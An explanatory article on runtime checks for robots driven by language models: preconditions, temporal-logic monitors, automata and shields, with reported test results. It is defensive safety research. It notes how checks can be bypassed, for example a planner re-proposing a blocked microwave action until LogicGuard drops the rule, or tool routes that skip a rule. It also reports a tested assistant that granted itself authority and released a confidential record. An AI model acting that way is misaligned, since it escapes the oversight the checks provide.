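# Formal runtime shields and model judgment for blocking unsafe robot actions

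## A robot's proposed action and the check that can stop it

A robot that takes instructions in ordinary language usually relies on a learned model to choose its actions. A real or simulated robot controlled this way is called an embodied agent. Nobody can list in advance everything the model will propose, so engineers add a runtime check, which is any component that examines a proposed action before or during execution and can stop or change it. A formal check evaluates explicit rules over a symbolic or mathematical description of the robot's surroundings. Model judgment is a learned model's estimate of whether an action or plan is dangerous. Each can fail where the other works, so some systems, here called hybrids, let both affect whether an action runs.

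### From the instruction to the motors

Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to warm the soup. A planner, now usually a large language model or a vision-language model (which takes images as well as text), breaks the request into steps. It chooses them from a list of named skills the robot can already perform, such as open, place, carry and turn on. The plan might be to take the bowl from the fridge, open the microwave, put the bowl inside, close the door and heat the soup for two minutes. Lower layers of the system turn each step into movement.

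*Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025) describes a conventional version of the whole stack. At the top, a language model writes either the sequence of sub-tasks or a problem file in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, for a classical planner to solve. A middle layer converts each sub-task into a call to the robot's software. At the bottom, the motion-planning package MoveIt2 finds a collision-free path and computes the joint angles that put the hand where the path requires (inverse kinematics). *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) divides the stack in much the same way and adds a feedback loop, in which the perception system sends the new situation to the planner after each action so that the planner can correct the rest of the plan.

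In many robots, a second learned model replaces the motion planner. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes camera images, an instruction and often the robot's joint positions, and outputs movement. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) writes it as a conditional distribution $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, l)$, the probability of action $a_t$ at time $t$ given all observations so far and the instruction $l$. Some VLAs output a chunk of several future actions from a single observation. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system in which a reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, plans the task and tracks its progress while a VLA produces the motor control. The reasoning model uses the VLA as one of several tools, and *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that developers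 can declare navigation software as a tool in the same way.

The layers can also merge. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), an evaluation of the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra as a robot controller, notes that the strongest current models can issue actions directly from the robot's observations. If the model doesn't select a named skill before it issues an action, a check written in terms of skills can't be applied.

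A check can sit at any of four points along this route. The earliest is the instruction. SafeGate, presented in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026), intercepts every command before planning starts and authorizes it, rejects it or asks a person a question. It can therefore stop an order to throw a knife at someone before the order reaches the planner. But a harmless instruction such as "warm the soup" can still lead to unsafe actions. *OGAM* (2026), a study of VLAs under systematic testing, records two failures that screening the instructions would not have caught. The model OpenVLA, told to put a rack in the stove, switched the stove on and left it unattended, and in another episode it dropped a bowl from a height.

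The next place for a check is the plan, before the robot moves. A program can simulate the proposed actions in order, updating a description of the kitchen after each one, and look for problems. This catches a missing step, provided the kitchen stays as described. A check on each action just before a skill runs can use fresh observations instead. *Physical Agentic AI* (2026) uses ordinary procedural code for this check and gives it sole authority to move the robots, so the language model can only propose actions. Sole authority matters because the check can't stop actions that bypass it.

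The motion command, a list of numbers such as hand velocities or joint torques, comes last. Checks on it have to be fast. Li and colleagues describe an arrangement in which one loop checks geometric and force limits about a hundred times a second and another consults language or vision models about once a second. The numbers in a motion command are useful for checking speed and clearance, but they can't show whether the bowl is full. A check that approves a whole chunk of movements at once also relies on an observation that becomes more out of date with each movement.

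An action that passes a check at one point may still fail a check at another point, or a different check at the same point. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that confirms that the arm can make a requested motion and that it has settled near its target. Collisions along the way and task completion need separate checks. The survey also lists checks that run after a step, which cannot stop that step but can prevent the next one.

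When a check finds a problem, the robot has to do something else instead. The possible responses are these:

- Block: the robot does not perform the action and stays as it is.
- Modify: the check replaces the command with a nearby one that the rules allow, such as the same movement at a lower speed.
- Replan: the planner receives the refusal, ideally with the reason, and proposes different steps.
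- Retreat: the robot goes back to an earlier or known safe condition, for instance by returning a pan to the stove.
- Stop: the robot halts, and in SafeGate's monitor it also rejects every later action.
- Ask a person: the robot waits while someone supplies missing information or makes the decision.

In machine safety, an emergency stop is a function that a single human action triggers, so a software stop of this kind should not be mistaken for one. Google DeepMind designs its robot models to stop work when they detect a person entering the robot's area, but its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that the feature "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

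### States, traces and hazards

Whether an action is dangerous depends on where and when the robot performs it. In Huang and colleagues' example, "move forward" is fine in open space and catastrophic near a cliff. A check therefore needs a description of the situation, called the state. In SafeGate's plan check, the state records the robot's location and what it holds, where the objects are, which of them are hot, sharp or sealed, how far away each known person is, which doors and containers are open, and which appliances are on. A predicate is a statement that is true or false in a given state, such as "metal is in the microwave". Grounding means linking such words to the actual objects, states and actions around the robot. The trace is the sequence of states and actions so far.

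For danger itself, much of the field borrows from machine safety. The standard ISO 12100, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), defines harm as "physical injury or damage to health" and a hazard as a "potential source of harm". Between them it places the hazardous situation, in which a person is exposed to at least one hazard. Obi and colleagues draw this as a chain:

hazard → hazardous situation → harm

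A kitchen knife is a hazard even in its drawer. A child within reach of the blade is in a hazardous situation, and a cut is harm. A runtime check should prevent the hazardous situation, because waiting for harm is too late and forbidding all hazards would mean a kitchen without knives or heat. The standard also assumes that a hazard will sooner or later lead to harm if nobody takes protective measures, so an action that exposes someone to danger counts against the robot even if nobody is hurt.

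ISO 12100 leaves out damage to property, animals and the environment. This is a problem for household robots, which can ruin a microwave without injuring anyone. The International Electrotechnical Commission's definition in IEC's *hazardous situation* (2013) also covers the exposure of property, livestock and the environment. The wording of ISO 12100 may change, since DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a notice from the German standards institute, lists a new draft from July 2026.

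Obi and colleagues turn the chain into a condition on traces. Let $H$ be the set of foreseeable hazardous situations for a command in a given scene and for a given user, and let $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$ be the states that the plan passes through. The command is operationally safe if

$$\forall s_i,\ \forall h \in H:\ \neg h(s_i),$$

or in words, if no state along the way is one of the listed hazardous situations. The formula is exact, but everything turns on $H$. A danger that nobody foresaw is not in the set, and a plan can satisfy the condition while walking straight into it.

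### Four hazards in one kitchen

The soup can go wrong in at least four ways, and they make different demands on a check.

In the first case, someone has left a fork in the microwave. Starting the microwave is usually safe, but the fork makes it dangerous. A check can block the action using only this information about the current state, without a record of the robot's earlier actions or its later plans.

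In the second, the robot heats the soup on the stove, serves it and goes off to its next job with the burner still on. No single step here is wrong. The burner had to be on for the soup to get warm, and a snapshot of a lit burner looks the same after one minute as after forty. What went wrong is that the step of turning it off never came. To catch this a check needs a rule about sequences, and either a plan to read ahead in or a memory of the trace. (One could add "minutes since the burner came on" to the state and write a rule about that, but this only moves the memory into the state.)

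The third hazard arises when the robot, to make room for the bowl, moves a knife from the counter to a low table beside a small child. The robot's rules cover metal in microwaves and burners left on, and perhaps handing sharp objects to people, but not where a knife may be put down. Even with perfect sensors, a formal check that enforces these rules allows the action. The specification, which is the set of written rules that the check enforces, is incomplete because it permits some behaviour that its designers would call unsafe. Obi and colleagues call dangers like this consequential, because the movement itself goes well but its outcome puts somebody at risk. Designers could easily add a rule about knives and children, but it is hard to think of that rule and all similar ones beforehand.

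The fourth arises during the motion. The robot correctly plans to carry the pan of hot soup to the table, and a symbolic state has the pan on the stove before the action and on the table after it. In between, the grip is slightly off-centre, the arm accelerates too hard, and the pan slips. Neither the plan nor the choice of skill shows this problem. A check has to use continuous quantities such as tilt, speed and grip force, and react while the arm is moving.

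### Misses and false alarms

A check can be wrong in two directions. A miss is a dangerous action that it lets through. A false alarm is a safe action that it blocks, and the robotics literature also calls a habit of false alarms over-refusal. Their rates have different denominators:

$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{\text{misses}}{\text{all dangerous actions}}, \qquad \text{false alarm rate} = \frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{all safe actions}}.$$

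Either number alone is nearly worthless. A check that blocks everything never misses, and one that blocks nothing never raises a false alarm.

Most of what a kitchen robot does is safe, so even with a low false alarm rate, most of the actions a check blocks can be safe ones. In an invented example, a robot proposes 1,000 actions, two of them dangerous, and the check blocks both but also blocks 3 percent of the safe ones. That is about thirty safe actions, so roughly fifteen of every sixteen interruptions are needless, and the owner will probably switch the check off.

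Published rates also differ in what they count. Obi and colleagues count whole commands, and treat a question to the user as a block because the task does not run. A filter on motion commands may make a hundred decisions a second, so its rates are not comparable to theirs. Rates also depend on who decides which actions were dangerous. ISO 12100 defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. Both are matters of degree, so someone has to choose the threshold that separates safe actions from dangerous ones.

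### Written rules and trained judgment

The two families of check differ in where their knowledge comes from. In a formal check, it comes from rules that someone wrote down. The rule for the fork might be that "metal is in the microwave" must be false before the microwave starts. People can read such a rule and dispute it, and given the same description of the state, it always returns the same answer. The family runs from simple conditions like this one through rules about sequences and shields, which permit only actions after which the rules can still be kept, to barrier functions, which limit motion commands by a mathematical measure of how safe the robot's position is. (The vocabulary can mislead. In ISO 12100 a guard is a physical barrier, whereas in SafeGate it is a condition that must hold before an action.)

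Model judgment relies on knowledge from training. A model that has learned from enough text and pictures of family life may well flag the knife on the low table even if nobody has written a rule about knives and toddlers. However, no one can predict what it will flag. Huang and colleagues point out that two wordings of the same request can make a language-driven robot behave differently, and there is no obvious reason a judge built from the same sort of model would be immune.

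The label "formal" should be read with care because many systems that carry it depend on a learned model for their inputs. SafeGate's decision gate, for example, is a short, deterministic sequence of rules. It rejects a command if a severe hazard cannot be prevented, refers it to a person if critical information is missing, and otherwise authorizes it. But a language model writes the report that tells the gate which hazards exist, how severe they are and whether they are preventable. If that report omits a child near the robot and no other hazard or unknown triggers a rule, the gate authorizes the command.

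Learned models have other roles in the check, too. Li and colleagues describe RoboGuard, in which a language model translates a sentence such as "Stay away from laptop" into a logical formula for the robot to obey. They also note that a vision-language model may supply the context used to set a geometric filter's bounds. Even when engineers write every rule by hand, a learned detector commonly determines whether the rules' predicates are true. If the detector mistakes the steel fork for a plastic one, "metal is in the microwave" evaluates to false, and the rule lets the microwave start.

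## Preconditions and rules about sequences of actions

A formal check can be as small as a condition on one action. The idea comes from automated planning, where a program needs a description of what each action requires and what it changes before it can put actions in order. STRIPS, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971 and which planned for the robot Shakey, describes an action with three lists: its preconditions, which are the facts that must hold beforehand, the facts it makes true, and the facts it makes false. Any fact that the action neither makes true nor makes false stays as it was. The planning language PDDL keeps this scheme. Switching on the kitchen's microwave might look like this:

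```
(:action switch-on
  :parameters   (?m - microwave)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?m) (has-power ?m) (door-closed ?m))
  :effect       (running ?m))
```

Each of the three preconditions names something without which the action fails. A microwave with an open door does not start, so a plan that ignores the door does not work. The fork is another matter, because with a fork inside, the microwave starts perfectly well. To keep the robot from starting it, an engineer adds one more condition:

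```
(not (exists (?x - object) (and (metal ?x) (inside ?x ?m))))
```

Safety preconditions use the same notation as ordinary preconditions, but they test whether the robot is permitted to perform an action, not whether it is able to.

The difference shows when somebody forgets a condition. If the condition about the door is missing, the action fails and the error message reveals the gap. Without the condition about the fork, the action succeeds with no error message, and the first sign of the gap is sparks. A system that gathers its rules from failed actions will therefore collect many rules about what the robot can do but very few about what it is allowed to do. Similarly, an engineer doing maintenance who deletes preconditions because the action works without them will delete the one about the fork.

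*LabGuard* (2026) turns written laboratory rules into runtime monitors. One monitor blocks any transfer that would mix hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach, because the mixture gives off chlorine gas. A pipetting robot could otherwise make this transfer easily.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a small language for rules of this type. Each rule has a trigger (the event that makes the check run), a list of predicates to test, and a response. The fork rule could read:

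```
rule @no_metal_in_microwave
trigger
    turn_on
check
    target_is_microwave
    metal_inside
enforce
    stop
end
```

The rule fires when every predicate under "check" is true, so the engineer writes down the dangerous condition, whereas a PDDL precondition states the safe one. The predicates are ordinary Python functions. For a household robot, evaluating them took 1.11 milliseconds on average, which is negligible compared with the seconds a language model takes to plan.

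A rule tied to one named action covers only that action. Many microwaves also start when someone presses "+30 seconds", and if the robot has a separate skill for that button, using it won't trigger the rule above. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) found this gap in their own system, which checks a simulated assistant that plans medical evacuations. One of their rules governed where confidential records could go, but three of the assistant's tools (creating a record, copying one, and deriving a summary) could put a record in a forbidden place without triggering the check. Their remedy was a test that tries every such tool and requires a refusal each time.

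### Rules about a whole trace

No condition on a single action can catch the forgotten burner. Catching it requires a rule about the order of actions, usually written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced to computer science in 1977.

Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, define LTL over infinite sequences, which suits a robot that patrols a building indefinitely. A kitchen task comes to an end, so a variant for finite traces fits it better. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, use that variant to supervise software agents. Write the trace as $\sigma_0, \sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_n$, where $\sigma_i$ is the set of predicates that are true at step $i$. On top of "and", "or" and "not", the logic has four operators. At step $i$:

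- $X\varphi$ ("next") holds if there is a step $i+1$ and $\varphi$ holds at it.
- $F\varphi$ ("eventually") holds if $\varphi$ holds at some step from $i$ to $n$.
- $G\varphi$ ("always") holds if $\varphi$ holds at every step from $i$ to $n$.
- $\varphi\, U\, \psi$ ("until") holds if $\psi$ holds at some step $j$ from $i$ to $n$, and $\varphi$ holds at every step from $i$ up to but not including $j$.

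A trace obeys a rule if the rule's formula holds at step 0. A formula can mean something different when the trace is finite. Tumova and colleagues use $G F\,\text{kitchen}$ for a robot that must keep returning to the kitchen. On a finite trace, the same formula only requires the robot to be in the kitchen at the last step, because it can postpone the visit until then.

**Never.** The fork rule becomes

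$$G\,\neg(\text{microwave\_on} \wedge \text{metal\_inside}).$$

This rule is about states, so it applies no matter which button starts the microwave. But the check has to predict what each skill will do, or it will detect the violation only once the microwave is running.

**Only after.** Suppose the robot must look inside the microwave before starting it. The obvious formula is $\neg\text{start}\; U\; \text{looked}$, but it contains a surprise. "Until" requires its right-hand side to come true at some point, so the robot would have to look inside the microwave even on a day when nobody wants anything heated. The version that engineers usually intend is

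$$(\neg\text{start}\; U\; \text{looked}) \;\vee\; G\,\neg\text{start},$$

which people often abbreviate as $\neg\text{start}\; W\; \text{looked}$, with $W$ for "weak until". This is still too generous, because one look in the morning covers the whole day, including the fork that someone puts in at noon. A better rule starts afresh whenever the door opens:

$$G\big(\text{door\_opens} \rightarrow (\neg\text{start}\; W\; \text{looked})\big).$$

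When a rule requires permission before an action, it also matters who gave the permission. The assistant that Kekatos and colleagues tested had access to the tool that grants authority to release a record. It granted itself the authority and then released the record, and the rule allowed this. The team changed the check to accept only authority granted by someone else.

**Within $k$ steps.** For the stove, with a limit of three steps, the rule is

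$$G(\text{burner\_on} \rightarrow F_{\le 3}\,\neg\text{burner\_on}),$$

where $F_{\le 3}\,\psi$ is shorthand for $\psi \vee X(\psi \vee X(\psi \vee X\psi))$, or "$\psi$ now or at one of the next three steps".

Counting steps is a poor way to measure time, because simmering a stew for an hour and putting down a spoon each count as one step. Tumova and colleagues describe metric temporal logic and signal temporal logic, which attach time intervals to the operators, so that a rule can require the burner to be off within twenty minutes. Steps are also easy to miscount. Kekatos and colleagues point out that a single action often makes several facts true at once, and a program that feeds these facts to the monitor one by one gives each its own step. Every step limit in the rules is then wrong, and no error message appears.

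### From formula to automaton

A monitor does not have to go back over the whole trace at each step. Every LTL formula over finite traces has an equivalent deterministic finite automaton, which is a fixed set of states with a table that gives the next state for each possible observation. The monitor only has to store the current automaton state. (The automaton can be large. In the worst case its size grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.) The stove rule needs five states:

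| State | Meaning | Next state if the burner is off | Next state if the burner is on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | burner off | A | B |
| B | burner on, three steps left | A | C |
| C | burner on, two steps left | A | D |
| D | burner on, one step left | A | E |
| E | limit exceeded | E | E |

The monitor begins in A. Here is the soup, in a five-step trace:

| Step | Action | Burner afterwards | Automaton state |
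|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | put the pan on the stove | off | A |
| 2 | switch the burner on | on | B |
| 3 | heat the soup | on | C |
| 4 | pour the soup into a bowl | on | D |
| 5 | carry the bowl to the table | on | E |

If the monitor runs before each action and predicts the action's effect, it can intervene at step 5. In state D, it accepts only an action after which the burner is off, so it rejects carrying the bowl to the table.

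After step 4, the robot is on its way to breaking the rule but has not yet broken it. Monitors therefore commonly give one of three verdicts. "Violated" means that no continuation of the trace could comply with the rule, "satisfied" means that no continuation could break it, and "undecided" covers everything else. The verdict is "violated" in state E and "undecided" in states A to D. It is never "satisfied" for the stove rule, because a robot that has complied so far can still leave the burner on later. The basic rule about looking inside the microwave is satisfied as soon as the robot has looked.

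Xiao and colleagues split "undecided" into two cases, according to whether the trace would obey the rule if it ended now. Among states A, B, C and D, it would do so only in A. This distinction is useful at the end of a task, because a robot that reports that it has finished while the automaton is in C has broken the rule, even though it had two steps left to comply.

### What a monitor can enforce

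Monitoring theory distinguishes safety properties from liveness properties. A safety property, such as "never run the microwave with metal inside", rules out something bad. Any violation occurs by some definite point in the trace, and nothing that happens afterward can undo it. A liveness property, such as "the burner must eventually go off", requires that something good eventually happens, and any unfinished trace can still be continued in a way that satisfies it. Adding a deadline turns this second example into a safety property, because once the deadline passes without the burner going off, nothing later can satisfy the requirement.

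Fred Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor whose only power is to halt a program before its next step can enforce only safety properties. The monitor has to decide from the trace so far, and halting rules out every continuation, so it should halt only if all of them are bad. It can't enforce "the burner must eventually go off" because, at any point, the robot might still turn the knob at the next step.

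The software supervisor of Xiao and colleagues uses the same rules to block actions during a run and to grade the completed trace afterwards. For safety properties, Xiao and colleagues prove that the two uses agree whenever the rule's assumptions about the environment hold. They can differ for a rule of the form $G(\text{trigger} \rightarrow F\,\text{response})$. If the trigger occurs and the response never follows, the supervisor blocks nothing during the run but fails the trace afterwards.

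Adding a deadline does not ensure that the burner gets turned off. Suppose the monitor is in state D and blocks the robot from carrying the bowl away. If only actions count as steps, the trace stops growing and the rule remains formally unbroken while the pan boils dry. If the limit is in minutes, the deadline passes anyway, because the monitor cannot stop time. Halting the robot is enough to enforce a prohibition on its own actions, but the burner stays hot until somebody or something turns it off.

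Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker studied monitors with more powers. Their edit automata can suppress an action and let the program carry on, and they can also insert actions that the program never proposed. For the burner, the action to insert is obvious. AgentSpec offers both kinds of response: "stop" ends the task, and "invoke_action" performs an action that the rule's author chose in advance. (A learned model can also infer such duties from the instruction, as in *RoboSafe* (2025), a hybrid that a later section describes.)

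Not all of this theory applies to a kitchen robot. An edit automaton can enforce many extra rules by withholding actions until it is clear that the sequence will end well, then releasing them together. A shop's software can do this by withholding a shipping order until the payment arrives. But if a monitor withheld "switch the burner on" until the robot proposed "switch the burner off", the robot would keep the rule without heating the soup. Inserted actions also have their own preconditions. Turning a knob requires a free hand and a position near the stove, and a robot at step 5 may have neither. To ensure that the robot will still be able to keep the rule, a check has to look further ahead, which is the job of a shield.

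### How the checks did in tests

In 2024 Yang, Raman and colleagues, in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, attached an LTL monitor to a language-model planner. People write constraints in English, such as "You must close the fridge if you have ever opened it". A language model translates them into LTL, experts correct the formulas, and the system combines them into one automaton. The monitor rejects any action that leads to a state from which the automaton cannot reach an accepting state, and it returns the reason to the planner. It also rejects ending the task unless the automaton is in an accepting state, so the robot cannot declare the task done with the fridge open. A monitor that only blocks actions can do little more than this to enforce a duty, because it cannot make the planner propose closing the fridge.

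Yang and colleagues tested this with three versions of the same GPT-4 planner on 20 tasks in the household simulator VirtualHome, with one to five constraints per task. In the tests that involved handling objects, the planner satisfied the constraints in 30 percent of runs when it was not given them, and in 56 percent when they were in its prompt. With the monitor and expert-checked formulas, it satisfied them in 100 percent of runs and still completed 98 percent of the tasks. When experts did not correct the formulas, safe runs fell to 94 percent and completed tasks to 88 percent because some of the translations were wrong, a problem covered in a later section.

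They also ran two tasks on a Spot robot with up to ten constraints each. All runs with the monitor were again safe, compared with 34 percent for the planner that had the constraints only in its prompt. With more than five constraints, that planner had no safe runs. A separate precondition checker handled what was physically possible, for instance that the robot cannot pick up the mail from across the room. This kept physical limits separate from rules about what the robot was allowed to do.

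The 100 percent safety rate is unsurprising, because a run counted as safe if it never broke the constraints, and the monitor enforced those same constraints using the true value of every predicate from the simulator. Any lower figure would point to a programming error. The more interesting results are that the tasks still got done and that constraints in a prompt became less effective as their number grew. But the model tested dates from June 2023, and current models may follow a list of ten rules much better.

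Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on a simulated household robot with tasks from SafeAgentBench, a collection of dangerous instructions and harmless counterparts. Without AgentSpec, the share of dangerous tasks the robot carried out varied by hazard category. It was highest for breakage, at 79 percent, and was 29 percent for fire. With AgentSpec, the robot carried out no dangerous tasks in any of the ten categories, and its completion of safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. The team wrote the rules by hand from detailed descriptions of the risks, and twelve rules were enough for 250 dangerous cases.

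One of these rules, about pouring, handled 96 cases by itself. It lets the robot pour liquid only onto things on a list of what may get wet, which includes houseplants but not laptops. A list of permitted targets prevents dangers that nobody thought of, such as pouring water over a power strip, but it also causes false alarms. For example, the robot could not serve soup if soup bowls were missing from the list.

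Two other teams have since run AgentSpec rules on tasks from the same benchmark, with much worse results. In *AutoSpec*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 100 traces of a simulated household robot, labelled 52 of them unsafe, and applied expert-written AgentSpec rules. The rules missed 35 of the 52 unsafe traces (67 percent) but raised no false alarms on the 48 safe ones. *RoboSafe* reports that dangerous plans ran to completion in 61 to 74 percent of cases with AgentSpec, depending on the planner, compared with 83 to 86 percent without it. On long tasks with a requirement about order or timing, the planners produced a safe plan in 8 to 12 percent of cases with AgentSpec and 8 to 14 percent without it.

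Both teams had a reason to welcome weak results from AgentSpec, since *RoboSafe* presents a competing system and Ma and colleagues present a method for improving the rules. They also used different planners, and Ma and colleagues did their own labelling. Still, the results are consistent if they are read as measuring the rules rather than the system that enforces them. AgentSpec reliably stops what its rules describe, but how much of the danger those rules cover depends on who wrote them and for which cases. Ma and colleagues' method repairs rules by finding the predicates that best separate unsafe traces from safe ones. On the 30 percent of traces held out from learning, the repaired rules caught 89 percent of the unsafe traces, and 80 percent of their alarms were correct.

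Another reason for the poor results on long tasks is that an AgentSpec rule fires on a single event. Its predicates can consult the earlier trajectory, so a programmer could write the stove rule inside one, but the language has no temporal operators to make this easy. Kekatos and colleagues measured the effect of having no memory by building a check in the style of AgentSpec that judged each call alone. It missed 67 percent of the multi-step violations and refused 33 percent of the legitimate traces. Their suite has only nine traces of each kind, they wrote it themselves, and the agent was office software, so the exact rates mean little for robots. Both kinds of error do carry over, because a check with no record of whether someone has given permission must either refuse actions that had permission or allow actions that did not.

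*LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025) uses a language model to write the temporal rules. One model plans, and another studies completed runs and proposes rules of the form $G(\varphi_s \rightarrow X\varphi_a)$, which mean that whenever condition $\varphi_s$ holds, the next action must or must not be a particular one. A verifier then checks each new action against these rules. On 100 simulated household tasks from the Behavior benchmark, the planner Inner Monologue completed 47 percent by itself and 72 percent with LogicGuard. On the task of mining a diamond in the video game Minecraft, the share of failed actions fell from 23 to 4.5 percent, and the average number of actions in a successful run fell from 45.5 to 35.8.

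These improvements are mostly in competence rather than safety. The rules come largely from error messages and wasted effort. One prevents the planner from crafting a second wooden pickaxe, and another concerns soaking a rag before turning on the tap. The "safety" figure for Minecraft counts failed or illegal actions. To return to the microwave example, LogicGuard can learn about the door but not about the fork, because no simulator returned an error for that kind of danger. The design allows fixed safety rules written by experts, but the experiments used only rules from the model.

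LogicGuard also drops any rule that has blocked the planner too many times. This is sensible for efficiency rules, since one that keeps blocking actions is probably wrong, but it would be a serious flaw for safety rules. A planner could start the microwave with the fork inside by proposing the action repeatedly until the rule was dropped.

### The four hazards

The fork is the easy case, because a safety precondition on "switch on", an AgentSpec rule, and the "never" formula all catch it. The "never" formula does so for every skill that can start the microwave. All three depend on how reliably the fork is detected. If nobody has looked inside since the door last opened, the "only after" rule can at least make the robot look before starting the microwave.

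The five-state automaton detects at step 5 that the burner is still on. Whether this helps depends on the response. Blocking the next action leaves the burner on. Refusing to let the task end makes the planner more likely to include turning the knob. Inserting a "switch off" action solves the problem if the robot can reach the stove. The step limit also has to suit the dish, since three steps may be enough for soup but would cause a false alarm every time for a stew.

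The knife on the low table still passes every check because no rule mentions it. An engineer who thinks of the danger can easily write $G\,\neg(\text{sharp\_object\_within\_reach\_of\_child})$, but the predicate has to exist too. The four household predicates that Ma and colleagues give as examples test whether the robot is near a danger zone, handling something fragile, carrying liquid or using a heat source. None of them tests where a child is. In LogicGuard's household tests, the most common cause of failure was that the predicates could not express what mattered.

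"Always keep the pan of hot soup level" can be written as an LTL formula, but a monitor that receives a new state only when a skill ends will miss any tilt between those states. Signal temporal logic can express the requirement over the whole movement as $G(\theta_{\max} - \text{tilt} \ge 0)$, where $\theta_{\max}$ is the largest acceptable tilt. It also gives the smallest value of $\theta_{\max} - \text{tilt}$ during the movement, which shows how close the pan came to the limit.

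## Shields that keep a safe way open

A monitor that checks one step at a time can allow an action that breaks no rule but leaves the robot unable to keep the rule later. For example, under the stove rule with its three-step limit, suppose the robot is at the stove with the burner on, and the automaton is in state C, with two steps left. The robot proposes to carry a bowl to the table. The monitor allows this because it moves the automaton to D, which is still within the limit. But from the table the robot needs one step to walk back and another to turn the knob, and it has only one left. The monitor then rejects every action the robot proposes, so the burner stays on.

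Yang and colleagues' monitor would not prevent this, although it rejects any action after which the automaton cannot reach an accepting state. Switching the burner off would still return the automaton from D to A. The automaton does not record that the robot is standing at the table.

The same problem arises wherever doing nothing can break a rule, as it can for anything with momentum. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before the edge, while its driving still looks normal. They propose a shield, which a program computes in advance from the rules and a model of the surroundings.

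### A game against the environment

The program treats the robot's situation as a game between the robot and its environment, which stands for everything the robot does not control. In each round, the robot picks an action and the environment picks one of the outcomes that the model allows. The robot wins if the game never reaches a state that breaks a rule. Treating the environment as an opponent lets the program cover every allowed outcome, however unlucky.

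The game's states combine the states of the rule's automaton with those of the model. For the stove, two locations (stove and table) and four automaton states (A to D) make eight game states, and E is the lost state. In each round the robot can wait, walk to the other location or, at the stove, turn the knob. The environment's only move is to have someone stand in the way, in which case a robot that tries to walk stays where it is for that round.

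The winning region is the set of states from which the robot can avoid E forever, whatever the environment does. To find it, start with every state that breaks no rule and keep discarding those in which every action might lead outside the set:

$$W_0 = F, \qquad W_{i+1} = \{\, g \in W_i : \exists a\ \forall e\ \ \delta(g,a,e) \in W_i \,\}.$$

Here $F$ is the set of states that break no rule, and $\delta(g,a,e)$ is the state that follows $g$ when the robot does $a$ and the environment responds with $e$. The calculation goes like this:

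- Round 1: At the table in D, the burner will still be on after any action, so the next state is E. Discard this state.
- Round 2: At the table in C, waiting leads to the table in D. Walking leads to the stove in D if the way is clear, but to the table in D if it is not. Either action can end in a discarded state, so discard this one too.
- Round 3: At the table in B, the same reasoning applies with C in place of D.
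- Round 4: Nothing more goes. At the stove the robot can switch the burner off or leave it off, and at the table with the burner off it can wait.

| | A: burner off | B: three steps left | C: two steps left | D: one step left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the stove | winning | winning | winning | winning |
| At the table | winning | lost (round 3) | lost (round 2) | lost (round 1) |

The shield permits an action if every possible outcome lies in the winning region:

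| State | Wait | Walk | Turn the knob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stove, A | yes | yes | yes |
| Stove, B | yes | no | yes |
| Stove, C | yes | no | yes |
| Stove, D | no | no | yes |
| Table, A | yes | yes | out of reach |

So in this kitchen the robot may not leave the stove while the burner is on. This follows from the three-step limit and the possibility that someone is in the way, although nobody wrote it as a rule.

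Changing the model changes which states are losing and when the robot may leave the stove. If the way is always clear, the table in D is the only losing state, and the robot may leave for the table in B but not in C. If someone may be in the way and a guest may also light the burner whenever the robot is away from it, even the table in A is a losing state, and the robot can never leave the stove.

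Alshiekh and colleagues give a larger example, a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to two litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and up to one litre a second flows out. Once opened or closed, the valve must stay that way for at least three seconds. The game has 602 states, and its solution forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would add six litres, raising a level of 94 to 100, which is already too high. The engineers specified only the limits of the tank and the valve, and the program computed the safety margin.

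### Offering safe actions or overriding unsafe ones

Alshiekh and colleagues designed their shields for reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from rewards. Their preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. Their post-posed shield checks the action the agent has chosen and, if it is unsafe, replaces it with a safe one.

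A list of safe actions works only if the agent chooses from it. Pranger and Könighofer (2026) point out in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that the learning algorithm must support this restriction. A language-model planner can read the list in its prompt, but the surrounding software must still reject any answer not on it. A shield that overrides unsafe actions works even with a finished controller that has no information about the shield, so it suits a robot whose model came from another company.

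When a shield overrides an action, the replacement may have little to do with the task. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore suggest that the agent rank its actions and the shield take the highest-ranked safe one. Pranger and Könighofer leave the replacement to the user and mention simple options such as braking or doing nothing. But doing nothing at the stove in D would break the rule. A fixed replacement is acceptable only if it is on the shield's list in every state where the robot might need it.

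An agent can also keep proposing unsafe actions indefinitely if a shield corrects each one during training. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay in place after training.

### What the guarantee covers

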